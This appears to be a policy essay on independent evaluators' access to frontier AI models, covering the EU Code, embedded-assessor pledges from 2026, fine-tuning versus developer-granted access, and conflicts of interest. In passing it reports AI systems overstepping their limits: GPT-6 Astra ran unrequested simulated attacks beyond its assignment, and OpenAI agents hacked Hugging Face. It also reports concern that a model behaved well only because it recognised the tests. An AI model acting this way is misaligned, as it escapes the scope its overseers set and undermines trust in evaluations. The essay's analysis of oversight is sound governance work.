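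After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to its counterpart with the fewest safeguards. The exemption for models that are no riskier applies here too. Developers may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, if they follow rules on safety, user data and disclosure. A developer normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. These protections resemble the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, but they apply to evaluators whom the developer has accepted and don't clearly cover a customer who removes a model's refusals without asking.

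AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for external evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires that evaluators have enough technical access for whatever they are testing. It also recommends sharing system prompts, training information, internal results and known vulnerabilities where relevant.

The Forum recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access when a model's users can fine-tune it, so an evaluator's case for access depends partly on whether a public fine-tuning service exists. That case will be much weaker for OpenAI's models once OpenAI's service closes, although it will still apply to any that customers can fine-tune through Azure. The Code's elicitation rule doesn't depend on a public service in the same way, because a malicious user might steal a model's weights and fine-tune them.

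### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Charnock and colleagues found no case in which a developer had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days of access, and evaluators have often had far less. In 2025, AISI and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A reassuring result can be hard to interpret when testing is short. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived its testers, but Apollo was concerned that it might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. More time would have let evaluators try different tests, and internal transcripts might have helped them tell whether that was the reason.

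Some of the deepest access has gone to government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AISI, under voluntary agreements, which OpenAI describes in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. OpenAI and Anthropic have let the two institutes test several versions of their safeguards and have shared details such as how the safeguards worked, known vulnerabilities and classifier scores.

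In 2026, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were all simulated and went through software that the targets relied on. An ordinary customer could not have run this test. Even with the classifiers off, trained refusals could have lowered the model's scores on some tasks.

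Private organisations have also tested models before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, along with Apollo and Pattern Labs as outside testers of o3. In a separate METR evaluation, OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings didn't contradict its own. This was useful to METR, but yes-or-no confirmation is the lowest of the paper's three levels of disclosure for internal results. METR could not use it to check how hard OpenAI had tried to elicit the model's abilities.

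In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had tested each other's public models. Both had relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Since a developer can evidently relax safeguards for one outside tester while leaving them on for everyone else, the practical obstacles to doing the same for an independent evaluator can't be very large.

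Fine-tuning rights have been less common. OpenAI let Zhan and colleagues fine-tune GPT-4 in 2023, before it sold GPT-4 fine-tuning to customers, but the later arrangements with AISI, METR or Apollo don't seem to include such rights.

### The 2026 pledges on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". Later that month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

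An investigation that summer had already shown how little outsiders could do in a few days. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit examined the incident. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

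Anthropic announced relatively generous terms in October. It would give six METR employees access similar to its own risk assessment team's, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic's staff could tell them almost anything except user data, legal information and details of the models' architecture. The company could not forbid publication, but it could request redactions in categories defined in advance.

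OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments were much narrower than an employee's access:

| Assessor | Subject | Length of first assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, six people |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No fixed length announced |
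| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | No fixed length announced |

Apollo and Transluce will have longer than the Code's 20 business days. OpenAI is also sharing material that no fine-tuning customer sees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes source code, training data and model versions from partway through training, though each assessor gets only what OpenAI agrees is necessary for that assessor's work.

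These assessments mainly concern alignment, or whether a model does what its developer intends. They could show whether a model hides an ability, but they aren't designed to measure how much a cooperative model could help someone make a weapon. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that let METR sample versions of a model and run elicitation experiments. The quoted terms mention neither fine-tuning nor a helpful-only model. The first phase therefore does little to replace the capability tests that outsiders might run through a fine-tuning service.

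Critics argued that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seemed free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards existed for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance.

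### How granted access compares with public fine-tuning

The best version of granted access gives more accurate results than fine-tuning, but evaluators often don't get the best version:

| | Public fine-tuning | Access granted by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Approximates a helpful-only model, with classifiers still on | Can include the helpful-only model itself, without classifiers |
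| Timing | After release, usually on an older model | Can begin before release, but may last only days |
| Coverage | Any subject that screening and the terms allow, on models the provider offers | The newest models, on subjects the developer agrees to |
| Independence | The tester designs the study, but the provider can block it | The developer selects the evaluator and negotiates the scope |
| Security | Many customers, limited access | Few people, more sensitive access |

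Results from a fine-tuning service come too late to affect a company's decision about whether to release a model, so evaluators who want to inform that decision need access before release. The developer may still change the model during testing, in which case the evaluator should repeat at least some of the tests on the final version.

A public service makes it easier for one group to check another's results. If a developer gives one organisation access to a model for a week, nobody else can repeat the test unless the developer grants access again. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continued access to the same version, even after a newer one replaces it. Commercial fine-tuning offers this only until the provider retires the model, as is now happening at OpenAI.

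The two methods could also check each other, although for OpenAI's models the check would come more than a year late. Suppose a developer reports that its helpful-only model scores 40% on a published test, and an outsider who fine-tunes the public version gets 50%. If the training didn't teach the answers and the difference is too large to be chance, the developer has probably underestimated the model. If the outsider gets 30%, the fine-tuning may have damaged the model. An outsider can therefore show that an official score is too low, but not that it is high enough.

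### Leaks, misuse and staff time

Developers have good reasons to limit access. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its classifiers may learn how to defeat its safeguards, and a leak of those findings would help attackers. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. Evaluators who work with several companies might also unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another.

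Even the scores behind a model's answers can reveal trade secrets. In the usual design, a language model calculates a raw score for every possible token by multiplying a table $W$ by a list $h$ of $d$ internal numbers:

$$z = Wh.$$

Although $z$ has one score for each token in the vocabulary, it can vary in at most $d$ independent ways. Someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can therefore work out $d$, a measure of the model's size that companies often keep secret. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Carlini and colleagues as evidence that log-probabilities can reveal such details.

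They argue that developers can manage most of these risks with precautions used in other industries. An evaluator can use a model through an API, so the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on site under supervision. Temporary accounts can expire automatically, logs can record every action, and non-disclosure agreements can protect trade secrets. Tools such as secure enclaves, which process data without exposing it, could allow deeper access, but they are still cumbersome and inefficient for large computations.

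These safeguards make it reasonable to give a few vetted people access to a hosted helpful-only model. The developer may already have made such a model and can withdraw access at any time. White-box access is harder to justify on the same grounds, because someone who can see activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

Some safeguards also conflict with good testing. Detailed logs help a developer catch misuse, but they can expose the evaluator's questions. If the developer trained on those questions, a later model could score well without being more capable in general. The Code addresses this by forbidding developers to store or analyse an external evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission. In August 2026, Google took part in a pilot in which it could not see the evaluator's prompts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*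 (2026). Hiding the prompts protects the test, but the developer has to rely more on vetting to prevent misuse.

Outside access also takes staff time, because somebody has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a single contact person and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. They also note that companies already undertake external assessments that the law doesn't require, and infer that the benefits of wider access might outweigh its drawbacks. This is weak evidence that deeper access would be worthwhile, because companies may have volunteered only for the assessments that were cheap or convenient.

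### Who chooses the evaluators

An evaluator who depends on a developer's permission has reason to avoid antagonising it. The developer also decides what access to offer. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out practices among leading developers, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes them as confirming or adding evidence to claims about safety. An evaluator may do excellent work within the scope a developer sets without testing the claim that most needs testing.

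Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the assessment team and can choose which of its employees the team speaks to. Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may also request redactions of confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion.

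Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly how these restrictions affected its work. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. Readers can then tell whether Apollo found a model safe or was unable to check. According to thezvi, the public will not see Transluce's results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October could also make other employees afraid to volunteer information, whatever the reason for the firings. OpenAI fired them for allegedly breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

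Financial ties create another conflict of interest. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The EU Code requires that independent evaluators not depend financially on the developer. Accenture is large enough to argue that it doesn't depend on Anthropic, but it still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company.

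Nonprofits that pay for their own work avoid this conflict, but they still need the developer to grant them access. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. But these audits will check compliance, so an evaluator who wants a helpful-only model for a capability test may still have to ask the developer for it.
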